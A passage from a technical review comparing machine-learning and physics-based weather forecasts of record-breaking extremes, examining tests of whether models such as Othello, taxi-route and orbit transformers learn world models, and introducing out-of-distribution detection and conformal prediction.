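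Zhang and colleagues addressed the problem with several checks. On all days taken together, HRES's errors were not much larger than the learned models', so it did not seem to be exaggerating extremes. To account for false alarms, they also measured precision, the share of predicted records that happened, and recall, the share of actual records that the model predicted. Raising all of a model's forecasts increases recall but usually lowers precision, so they raised and lowered each model's forecasts by varying amounts and found that HRES had higher precision at the same recall. Finally, they compared HRES with a version of GraphCast on cases where both had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES was still more accurate, although there were far fewer of these cases.

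Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, object that errors which grow with the margin don't prove that a model has a cap. Even an ideal forecast of the average outcome would show the same pattern. Let $m$ be the forecast, $\sigma$ the spread of possible outcomes around it, and $r$ the record. If the outcomes $Y$ follow a bell curve, the average shortfall on the days that break the record is

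$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y-m\mid Y>r\,]=\sigma\,\frac{\varphi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{r-m}{\sigma},$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi$ the share of it below $z$. With a forecast of 39°C, a spread of 1°C and a record of 40°C, the forecast is on average 1.5°C too low on record days. If the tester counts only days above 41°C, the shortfall rises to 2.4°C.

This explains why the learned models fell short, but not why HRES did better. HRES simulates one possible outcome instead of predicting an average. If that outcome were a random draw from the same bell curve, then on record days it would still be too low by 1.5°C on average, and its typical error would be larger, at 1.9°C compared with 1.6°C for the average. HRES must therefore have used better information about those days, leaned towards extremes, or been tested against an easier target.

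The dataset used to score forecasts does seem to matter for temperature. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the learned models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, its best estimate of the weather when a forecast starts. On the days they picked from ERA5, that analysis was slightly less extreme for heat and cold. When they scored HRES and the operational versions of two learned models against the analysis alone, HRES still did best.

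Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison on a coarser grid, for forecasts two days ahead. On heat and cold records, all three learned models had smaller errors than HRES when the forecasts were checked against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when they were checked against ECMWF's analysis. On observed wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both datasets. The claim that physics-based forecasts do better on records is therefore fairly secure for the strength of record winds but uncertain for temperature.

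### Forecasting a range of outcomes

A forecast that gives only the average outcome can miss a record even when the model's range of possible outcomes correctly includes one. An ensemble, a set of forecasts for the same moment, shows that range. If 15 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the estimated chance of a new record is 30%. The Brier score is the squared difference between this probability and what happened, counting a record as 1 and no record as 0. Here it is 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it isn't. Averaged over all days, the score penalises both missed records and false alarms, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma.

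In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of its GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using forecasts for 2022. For heat records three days ahead, the Brier scores of the two machine-learning ensembles were 24% and 21% better, respectively. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

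Part of this advantage arises because the physics-based ensemble is known to give too narrow a range. Weather services usually correct such faults statistically before they publish a forecast. After a simple correction, only 9% to 16% of the records lay above all the physics-based forecasts, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the correction improved the Brier score by only 14%, so the learned ensembles still scored better.

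These results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records and ECMWF's analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. The results above used the analysis, on which both learned models had received extra training. With ERA5 as the truth, the ranking varied with the measure and the time of day. Wessel and colleagues therefore compared the forecasts with observations from 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles' Brier scores for records there were 7% to 19% better than the physics-based ensemble's, but about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the learned ensembles.

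Wessel and colleagues defined records relative to 1979 to 2017, but WeatherNext 2 was trained on data up to 2021, so some of the "records" may have fallen within the range of its training data. Van Velthoven and colleagues used 1979 to 2021 and tested four learned ensembles at increasing distances beyond the record, measured in standard deviations of each place's yearly extremes for that calendar month. In two-day forecasts of heat, the learned ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based ensemble at the record itself, and 55% to 62% better two standard deviations beyond it.

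The larger figure is weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems, because it rests on only 28 cases of such extreme heat, some of them probably from the same heatwaves. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat that extreme about eight times as often as it occurred, and the learned ensembles gained mostly by raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases themselves, three of the four learned ensembles scored worse than the physics-based one. That comparison is subject to the forecaster's dilemma, since an ensemble that predicts extreme heat too often will also catch more of it. The evidence is better for cold, where all four learned ensembles outscored the physics-based one on the 203 most extreme cases themselves. Results for wind were mixed, and one learned ensemble was clearly worse than the physics-based one.

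### Where a storm goes and how strong it gets

Newer ensembles also do well on the tropical cyclones that FourCastNet could not extrapolate to. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared WeatherNext 2, which they call FGN, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on storms from 2025. For each storm, they turned the positions in 49 forecasts into a probability map and checked the probability density at the storm's true position. WeatherNext 2's density was higher for about 90% of 41 storms, and was typically about 2.5 times that of ECMWF's ensemble.

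WeatherNext 2 and GenCast still tended to underestimate peak winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The learned models did reproduce the general rule that deeper storms have stronger winds. The rank correlation between lowest pressure and highest wind was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2 and −0.88 for the reference data. Reproducing this rule is a looser requirement than gradient-wind balance, because a model can rank storms correctly while making all their winds too weak.

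The researchers selected storms that had become hurricanes or typhoons, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often the models predict storms that never form. They excluded 12 of the original 53 storms because too few forecasts contained a recognisable version of them. Chalumeau and colleagues also cite a different benchmark, with other models and seasons, in which a US physics-based ensemble predicted storm paths better than the learned ensembles tested.

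The accurate path forecasts are consistent with the FourCastNet experiment. A storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds, which are not rare, and even the models trained without strong storms predicted paths about as well as the others. The learned models in the 2025 test were trained on many strong storms, so a lack of examples doesn't explain why their predicted winds were too weak. The cause may be the coarse training data, since ERA5 itself underestimates the winds in cyclones.

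### What the studies disagree about

Much of the apparent conflict comes from studies that asked different questions.

| Study | Learned models | Events | More extreme than the training data? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, cyclones | FourCastNet, single forecasts | 20 Category 5 storms | Yes, throughout the tropics | Far too weak |
| Sun and colleagues, Dubai | GraphCast and FuXi, single forecasts | One rainstorm | Only locally | GraphCast close, FuXi too weak |
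| Zhang and colleagues | Three models, single forecasts | Local records in 2020 | Mostly, but perhaps only locally | Physics-based forecast better |
| Wessel and colleagues | Two ensembles | Local heat records in 2022 | Partly, and perhaps only locally | Learned ensembles better |
| Chalumeau and colleagues | Two ensembles | 41 cyclones in 2025 | Not by design | Better positions, winds too weak |

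Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 published comparisons and found a similar difference between predicting when and where an event happens and predicting its strength. When a cold front crossed the US High Plains in December 2022, for example, the temperature in one place fell by 13.8°C in ten seconds. Learned models predicted the front's timing and location better than the operational physics-based models, but they didn't reproduce such a sharp drop. Messori and colleagues conclude that physics-based models still predict record-breaking events better, though almost all the evidence they reviewed on such events comes from models that give a single forecast.

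Forecasters can combine the strengths of machine-learning and physics-based models. Messori and colleagues describe a study of the July 2023 floods in northern China in which a regional physics-based model used large-scale weather forecasts from Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model. This extended useful predictions of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days.

The main disagreement is about whether machine-learning ensembles can forecast weather beyond anything in their training data. Zhang and colleagues expect them to have the same difficulty as single forecasts, because they are trained on the same record. Wessel and colleagues accept that the difficulty may exist, but reply that any such difficulty has not made the ensembles' forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics-based ensemble. Scores on local records can't resolve the disagreement, because a model's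 training data may include similar weather from other places.

The direct test would repeat the FourCastNet experiment with an ensemble model, removing the strongest events everywhere and checking how much probability the retrained model assigns to them. None of the ensemble studies in the table did this. The original 25 models each took about a week to train on four graphics processors, or 700 processor-days in all, and newer models need far more computing to train.

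## Testing whether a model has learned how the world works

A model that has learned the rules of its domain should cope with events more extreme than any in its training data, because the rules still apply to them. Good everyday scores don't show that a model has learned such rules, as with the FourCastNet models trained without strong cyclones. Researchers call an internal representation of a domain's states and rules a world model, but people use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to video generators, learned simulators and models that predict actions, and that different models may represent different parts of the world. Researchers test for a world model mostly in domains whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game, a street map or a simulated solar system.

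### Three claims and one shortcut

Saying that a model "has learned something about the world" can mean that it tracks the true state of its domain, that it relies on relations that still hold when conditions change, or that it correctly predicts what happens when someone intervenes. A model that relies on a shortcut can do none of these and still score well on an ordinary test.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate to help make its predictions.

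Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of scans, and 80% of the scans from hospital A show pneumonia, compared with 20% of those from hospital B. A rule that answers "pneumonia" whenever A's token appears, and "no pneumonia" otherwise, is right on 80% of held-out scans from these hospitals without using the lungs. Testing on more scans from the same two hospitals wouldn't expose the rule, because the token would predict pneumonia just as well in those scans. For the same reason, an ordinary test can't distinguish models that score equally on it but differently on a stress test.

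Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state behind an input $x$, in this case the patient's disease. A model that tracks the state gives the same answer for $x$ and $x'$ whenever $\phi(x)=\phi(x')$, and different answers when the states differ. The token rule gives different answers for identical lungs if the scans come from different hospitals.

The rule also relies on the share of A's scans that show pneumonia, which changes with the patients A admits. By contrast, the share of pneumonia patients with cloudy patches in their lungs should be similar everywhere, because pneumonia causes the patches.

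An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the world, and the notation $do(\cdot)$ marks it. In the example,

$$P(\text{pneumonia}\mid \text{token A})=0.8,\qquad P(\text{pneumonia}\mid do(\text{token A}))=0.5.$$

Putting A's token on every scan does not change who has pneumonia, so the pneumonia rate stays at the overall average of 50%, but the token rule would now diagnose pneumonia in everyone.

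### Reading and editing an Othello board

In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line, which flips their colour. A list of moves doesn't give the discs' colours, but a player needs to know them to tell which moves are legal. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

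Memorising games can't explain this. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy chose an illegal move 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

To test whether the model tracked the board, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the colour of each square from the model's activations. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. On a model with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong on about 26%, so most of the success came from what the model had learned. Simpler probes, which could only add up weighted activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a simple probe works if it labels each disc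 as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. A probe may therefore fail just because the researcher chose the wrong description of the state.

A successful probe can also be misleading, because a model can contain information that doesn't affect its output. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed to a different colour for one square, let the model finish its calculation, and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The model averaged 0.12 errors per board, counting both missing and illegal moves. Without the edit, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the same boards.

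The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The model had not been trained on such boards, so this is good evidence that it applied a general rule to whatever board it represented, at least when a single square was unusual.

### Two routes to the same corner

Checking whether a model makes legal moves is, on its own, a weak test of whether it has learned how a game works. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are seldom full. They therefore argue for tests that check more than one move ahead.

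They applied their tests to directions for New York taxis. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained models on lists that gave a start, a destination and each turn as a compass direction. They trained one model on shortest routes, one on shortest routes calculated with street lengths distorted to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

One test gives the model two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. The tester samples continuations that the model accepts after the first route, and the model passes if it also accepts them all after the second. A companion test uses routes that lead to different states, where some continuations are legal after one route but not the other. The tester measures how many of these the model accepts after the correct route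 and rejects after the other.

Vafa and colleagues also introduced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Distorted shortest routes | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | about 100% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Same place by two routes: passed | 10% | 5% | 50% |
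| Different states: distinguishing continuations recognised | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 1% of turns | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, detour at 10% of turns | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, detour at 75% of turns | 0% | 0% | 74% |

Without detours, 97% of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible. With detours at 1% of turns, about a third of its routes failed. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and if the test routes were similarly long, about a third of them would have included a detour. A single detour was therefore probably enough to ruin most of the routes that had one.

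The two-route test is strict because one disagreement fails the pair. If a tester samples 30 continuations and the model has an independent 2.3% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, the model passes about half the time. The 50% score for random walks is therefore compatible with a model that is usually right.

Vafa and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The result contained streets with impossible directions and streets that could exist only as flyovers. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was far from having recovered Manhattan's streets.

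### Inside the taxi models

A model can produce a wrong route because its map is wrong or because it tracks the taxi's position incorrectly on a correct map. To distinguish between these explanations, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations inside the random-walk model. They found an activation pattern for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections, these patterns identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy.

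To test whether the model used the patterns, the researchers chose two intersections next to the same destination, each needing a different final turn, and replaced the first intersection's pattern with the second's. The model gave the turn needed at the second intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never did so without an edit, and did so in 8% of trials when the replacement was a random intersection's pattern. The researchers could also use the model's activations during a ride to predict which intersection a street led to in 89% of cases. A separate set of activations encoded the direction of the destination, and removing it left the turns legal but made distant destinations hard to reach.

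The random-walk model therefore contained a good map, but it made errors because thousands of intersection patterns overlap in a limited number of dimensions. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can take over. Most of these errors are harmless because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the true one. The model can then recover its position from its record of recent intersections.

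The slips became serious on long routes. In training, the start and destination were typically 9 moves apart, while in the map test the median distance was 32. The taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go in 0.1% of training positions and 5.4% of test positions. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%. In a version of the detour test that used the least likely legal turns, the same change reduced failures only from 37% to 28%. Losing track of position explains most of the illegal turns, but many of the detour failures have other causes.

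The reanalysis overturns the original conclusion only for the random-walk model. For the model trained on shortest routes, the same method could reliably read the position at 13% of intersections and predict 24% of street connections. For the model trained on distorted shortest routes, the figures were 17% and 12%. Both models did encode the destination's direction in a usable form. Vafa and colleagues had reported that a probe found the position in more than 90% of examples for these models. The position figures may differ because the researchers used different probes, and because an average over examples gives more weight to busy intersections.

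Training data made the largest difference. Efficient routes are the natural choice for training a model to give efficient directions, but a model learns much more about the streets from random walks, because efficient routes contain few examples of recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The model trained on random games passed their tests and played almost perfectly after forced moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. Strategy alone may not explain the gap, because there were only about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones.

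The training goal also affects how much of the street map a model learns. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes taxi models trained to predict their own next internal state as well as the next turn. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, one of these models encoded 95% of the street connections, while a model of the same size trained only to predict the next turn encoded 82%.

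### Planets and Newton's law

A model can track the state of a system and still get the reasons for its behaviour wrong. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained them by a force,

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The two accounts agree on an undisturbed planet but differ after an intervention. Suppose a planet moves in a circle and the sun's mass suddenly doubles. Newton's laws put the planet on an ellipse that takes it to a third of its original distance from the sun. A program that only extends the curve so far would continue the circle.

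In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, giving it only the positions of the planets and sun at regular intervals. Its predictions of the next positions in new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the true force on the planets at 1% of the points in our own solar system. It predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

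For a broader test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on forces from about 10,000 systems and used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the results. On five samples of simulated systems, it produced five different formulas, all wrong. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time.

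That comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. A light planet's path doesn't reveal its mass, so the model had to infer the missing factor from two labelled forces in each test system, while the simple method received the masses directly. The result for our solar system is less open to this objection, because the researchers rescaled the forces so that the largest on each planet was 1, which removes the masses and leaves only the effect of distance.

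Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, without indicating which bins were close together. A weighted sum of the learned activations for the symbols recovered the true coordinates with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, which makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

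They also varied how many past positions the model could use. For a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give approximately

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+(\Delta t)^2\,\mathbf a(\mathbf r_t),$$

where $\mathbf r_t$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf a$ its acceleration, the force divided by the mass. The last two positions are therefore enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues probed the trained models for the force and for the dimensions of the ellipse.

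| Past positions available | Force, $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that used 100 positions fitted ellipses, as Kepler did, while the model that used two positions calculated forces. The ellipse-fitting model made better long-range predictions because errors in single positions affected it less. An engineer who chose between them by accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore reject the force-calculating model, even though it came closer to Newton's physics.

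The rebuttal shows that a general-purpose network can represent Newtonian forces, but under easier conditions. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. If the sun's mass varied, two positions would no longer determine the next one, and the model would need earlier positions to work out the mass. Restricting the model to two positions also leaves it little to calculate except the acceleration. Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based model would perform better on situations unlike its training data, but they didn't test this.

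### Disguised problems for language models

Training text for language models covers Newton's law and most standard puzzles, so a correct answer may be memorized. To check for this, testers can change the form of a familiar problem while keeping its logic the same. Geirhos and colleagues mention a language model that seemed to have learned to reason but fell to chance when testers removed superficial patterns from the questions.

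Vafa and colleagues (2024) applied the two-route test to a seating puzzle with three people and three seats. Different clues can leave the same single arrangement. For example, "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" leaves the same one as "A is in seat 1 and C is two seats away from A". A solver that tracks the possible arrangements should accept the same further statements in both cases. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but passed the two-route test only 21% of the time.

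In the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues gave a disguised physics problem to three 2025 models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt gave a planet's path around a sun as 450 pairs of coordinates. Ten of the points came with an "outcome", which was the size of the gravitational force, though the prompt did not identify it as a force. The models had to fill in the outcomes for the other 440 points.

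Anyone who recognises Newton's inverse-square law can predict the other outcomes from one labelled point. In the published example, the outcome is 0.0000291 at a distance of 27.0 from the sun. The last point is at a distance of 25.6, so its outcome should be $0.0000291\times(27.0/25.6)^2$, or about 0.000032. Most of the models' answers were poor, and symbolic regression did not recover the law from them.

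The failure is informative because all three models could surely have stated the law if asked, yet they didn't apply it to numbers without the usual label. But the experiment covered only five solar systems and one wording of the prompt. Models can also make arithmetic mistakes when writing out hundreds of numbers, and these can make symbolic regression return a wrong law even if the model was using the right one. The result doesn't show how language models of late 2026 would perform.

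### How far rules of thumb can go

A large enough collection of rules of thumb can behave exactly like a world model. For example, a list of the right next turn for every pair of intersection and destination in Manhattan would need about 21 million entries and would give perfect directions. But closing one street, which removes only one entry from a map of 9,846 streets, could make thousands of entries in the list wrong. Tests that change the task or the conditions are therefore better at detecting rules of thumb than tests with more of the same questions.

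The Othello experiments in the orbit study show in more detail what such rules might be. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to report the whole board, the reported boards often contained errors but frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. In another experiment, they gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned a model on 100 examples, and checked whether it treated different boards differently. The standard language-model design scored 0.63 for boards with different legal moves and 0.46 for boards with the same ones, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. The model seems to have learned mainly the parts of the board that affect the next move. Vafa and colleagues also cite two studies that found "bags of heuristics", one in an Othello model and one in language models doing arithmetic.

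This finding is compatible with that of Li and colleagues, whose edits showed that an Othello model used its representation of the board. They tested the model on legal moves, the task it had learned, while Vafa and colleagues tested which features a model carried over to new tasks. A model can use its representation of the board to find legal moves without relying on it for an unrelated task with 100 examples.

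A model with only a partial world model may fail a strict test and still have learned a great deal that carries over to other tasks. On the random-label test, learning to predict Othello moves had not made Vafa and colleagues' network any more consistent about identical boards. But when they trained the same network to judge which colour had more discs on the board, its accuracy was 96% if it had first learned to predict moves, compared with 75% if it started from random weights.

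Approximate models are normal in science too. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law of gravity predicts, but engineers still use the law to send spacecraft to other planets. A stress test needs to show whether a model's approximation holds for the input being tested, and a single verdict on whether the model "has a world model" doesn't settle that.

### What robustness implies about causal knowledge

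All these tests look for a world model and then measure how robust the behaviour is. Richens and Everitt (2024) worked in the opposite direction in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proving that sufficiently robust behaviour requires causal knowledge. A causal model records which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given its direct causes. An agent's regret, $\delta$, is how far its expected score falls short of the best possible.

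Suppose an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ after every local intervention on its environment and every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes one variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score. The model is exact if $\delta=0$, and for small $\delta$ its errors grow in proportion to $\delta$.

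A small example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. An agent earns one point for guessing correctly whether a lamp is on. A tester wants to find out how often turning on the switch lights the lamp. The true answer is 80%. The tester tells the agent that with probability $q$ someone will turn on the switch, and that otherwise someone will remove the bulb. The lamp is then on with probability $0.8q$, so an optimal agent changes its guess from "off" to "on" when $0.8q$ reaches 0.5, at $q=0.625$. The tester divides 0.5 by 0.625 and gets 80%. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.1 points, its guess may change anywhere between $q=0.56$ and $q=0.69$, and the tester's estimate can be between 73% and 89%.

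The proof assumes that the agent knows which intervention has occurred, that the best decision depends on the environment, and that its decision doesn't change the environment. The last condition holds for diagnosing a patient from a scan but not for driving a car. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that extends the result to agents whose decisions affect the environment. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions after such interventions.

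The demanding assumption is that the agent is robust to every local intervention on every relevant variable, and no real system has passed such a test. Richens and Everitt expect but don't prove that an agent that copes with only some shifts still reveals part of the causal model through its decisions. How much it reveals depends on which shifts it handles. Suppose a timer turns on a switch, and a lamp lights at the same moment. The switch may control the lamp, or the timer may control both. An agent can cope with every change to the timer without any information about which is true, and it may then fail the first time someone presses the switch by hand.

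The theorem shows that a robust agent's decisions contain the same information as a causal model. The agent needn't hold that information as a compact map or an equation, because a very long list of correct decisions would also satisfy the theorem. An agent that lacks the causal information must do badly after at least one of these shifts, though the theorem doesn't identify which one or how likely that shift is.

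### General agents and rare events

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result about agents that act over many steps. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe the current one, every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. It also assumes that the agent can be given any goal of up to $n$ steps in sequence, including goals that offer a choice between two sequences, and that its chance of reaching the goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

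Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state. An outsider who only observes the agent's choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In this method, the agent chooses between two goals that exclude each other, and its choice shows which is more achievable. For example, one goal might be for a door to open at most 60 times in 100 attempts, and the other for it to open more than 60 times. The choice is repeated with different numbers, and the number at which the agent switches goals shows roughly how often the door opens.

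The theorem covers agents with quite high failure rates, but only if they can pursue long goals. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that considers only the next step need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it is perfect. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

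For stress testing, the formula matters most when $P$ is small. An example is an agent that handles goals of 101 steps with $\delta=0.1$.

| True probability of the event | Largest possible error | Error as a share of the true probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 points | 15% |
| 1% | 1.5 points | 150% |
| 0.1% | 0.47 points | 470% |

The agent's competence guarantees that it estimates common events fairly well, but the agent could still treat a 1-in-1,000 event as impossible. To guarantee an error below 10% for that event, the agent would have to handle goals of about 222,000 steps. Richens and colleagues also conclude that agents with limited horizons or imperfect success may never have to learn about rare transitions. An agent may still have learned more than the formula guarantees, for example by combining simple physical rules.

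### What a correct world model guarantees

A model's prediction for a rare input will be right if the model has correctly learned the rules that govern the input, identifies the situation correctly, and applies the rules without error. This is an advantage over a model that has only learned which outcomes are common. For example, Newton's law of gravitation applies to a planet at a distance that no astronomer has ever observed. Where chance is involved, a correct model gives the right probabilities, but an outcome it rated unlikely can still happen.

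A model that has learned the rules can still make mistakes in applying them, as the taxi model with the good map did. If a system makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves, about 9% of 90-move routes contain at least one. The chance of a mistake on each move can also rise when a task is long or unusual. Even perfect equations can't give an accurate weather forecast for a particular day months ahead, because of the butterfly effect.

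A model that predicts correctly can still make an unsafe decision. A driving system might correctly predict that a manoeuvre has a 1% chance of injuring a cyclist and carry it out anyway, if its training gave too little weight to injuries.

A world model, like a formal proof, covers only the things it represents. A model with a perfect map of Manhattan's streets but no information about flooding will still route drivers through a flooded underpass.

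## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and failing safely

A car whose map leaves out flooding could still stop in time if its software detected that the scene ahead was unlike its training data. This requires a detector that gives each input $x$ a score $s(x)$ for how unfamiliar it is. If the score exceeds a threshold $t$, the system raises an alarm and switches to a fallback.

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel tested one of the simplest scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs in 2016. The score is one minus the probability that a classifier assigns to its top answer. A picture labeled "dog" with 97% probability scores 0.03, and one labeled "dog" with 40% probability scores 0.60. Other scores measure how far the network's activations for an input are from its activations for the training examples.

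Raising the threshold for flagging an input as unfamiliar reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Suppose the scores of familiar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, those of unfamiliar inputs follow a bell curve with mean 2 and the same standard deviation, and 100 of every 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar.

| Threshold | False alarms | Unfamiliar inputs missed | Share of alarms that are right |
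|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,850 | 16 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 2,273 | 50 | 2% |
| 3 | 135 | 84 | 11% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches 34 more unfamiliar inputs but raises about 13,600 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 400 times as harmful as a false alarm. Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing would give 50%. The detector in the table has an AUROC of 92%, which makes it seem better than any of the table's three rows does.

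### How well detectors work

Detectors do well on unfamiliar inputs that look nothing like the training data and much worse on those that resemble it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, includes tests on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. On inputs very different from ImageNet's, such as close-ups of textures, a score based on the model's top probability had an AUROC of about 85%, and a newer method that discards most of the network's activations reached about 96%. On objects from categories similar to ImageNet's, the figures were about 76% and 78%.

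Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that better engineering won't close this gap. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs learns only the features that separate the two, so it may confidently label an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane happens to have one of those features. A detector built from it may also flag a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog as unfamiliar merely because the image is hard to classify. The researchers found that larger models, more data and training on examples of outliers did not remove the problem. Their argument applies to detectors built from a classifier, which are the most common kind. Detectors that model the inputs themselves can fail too. In 2018 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues showed that image models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles rated pictures of house numbers as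 more probable than the photographs they were trained on.

Developers often tune a detector on a collection of known unusual inputs, so its score on that collection may not predict how well it detects new ones. A fairer test withholds an entire kind of unusual input during tuning. Researchers similarly withheld strong storms from a weather model, which then made wrong forecasts with no sign that they were wrong. With ten kinds of input, a team can tune on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat this for each kind. If the next new kind were drawn at random from the same pool as those ten, it would have a 1 in 11 chance of being harder to detect than all of them. But inputs that nobody anticipated may not come from that pool, so this estimate may not apply to them.

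### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed, turns the same counting argument into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability $1-\alpha$. The tester takes $n$ calibration examples that played no part in training, and gives each a score for how badly its correct answer fits the model's prediction. After sorting the scores, the tester picks the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and calls it $\hat q$. For a new input, the set $C(x)$ contains every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$. Then

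$$\Pr\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

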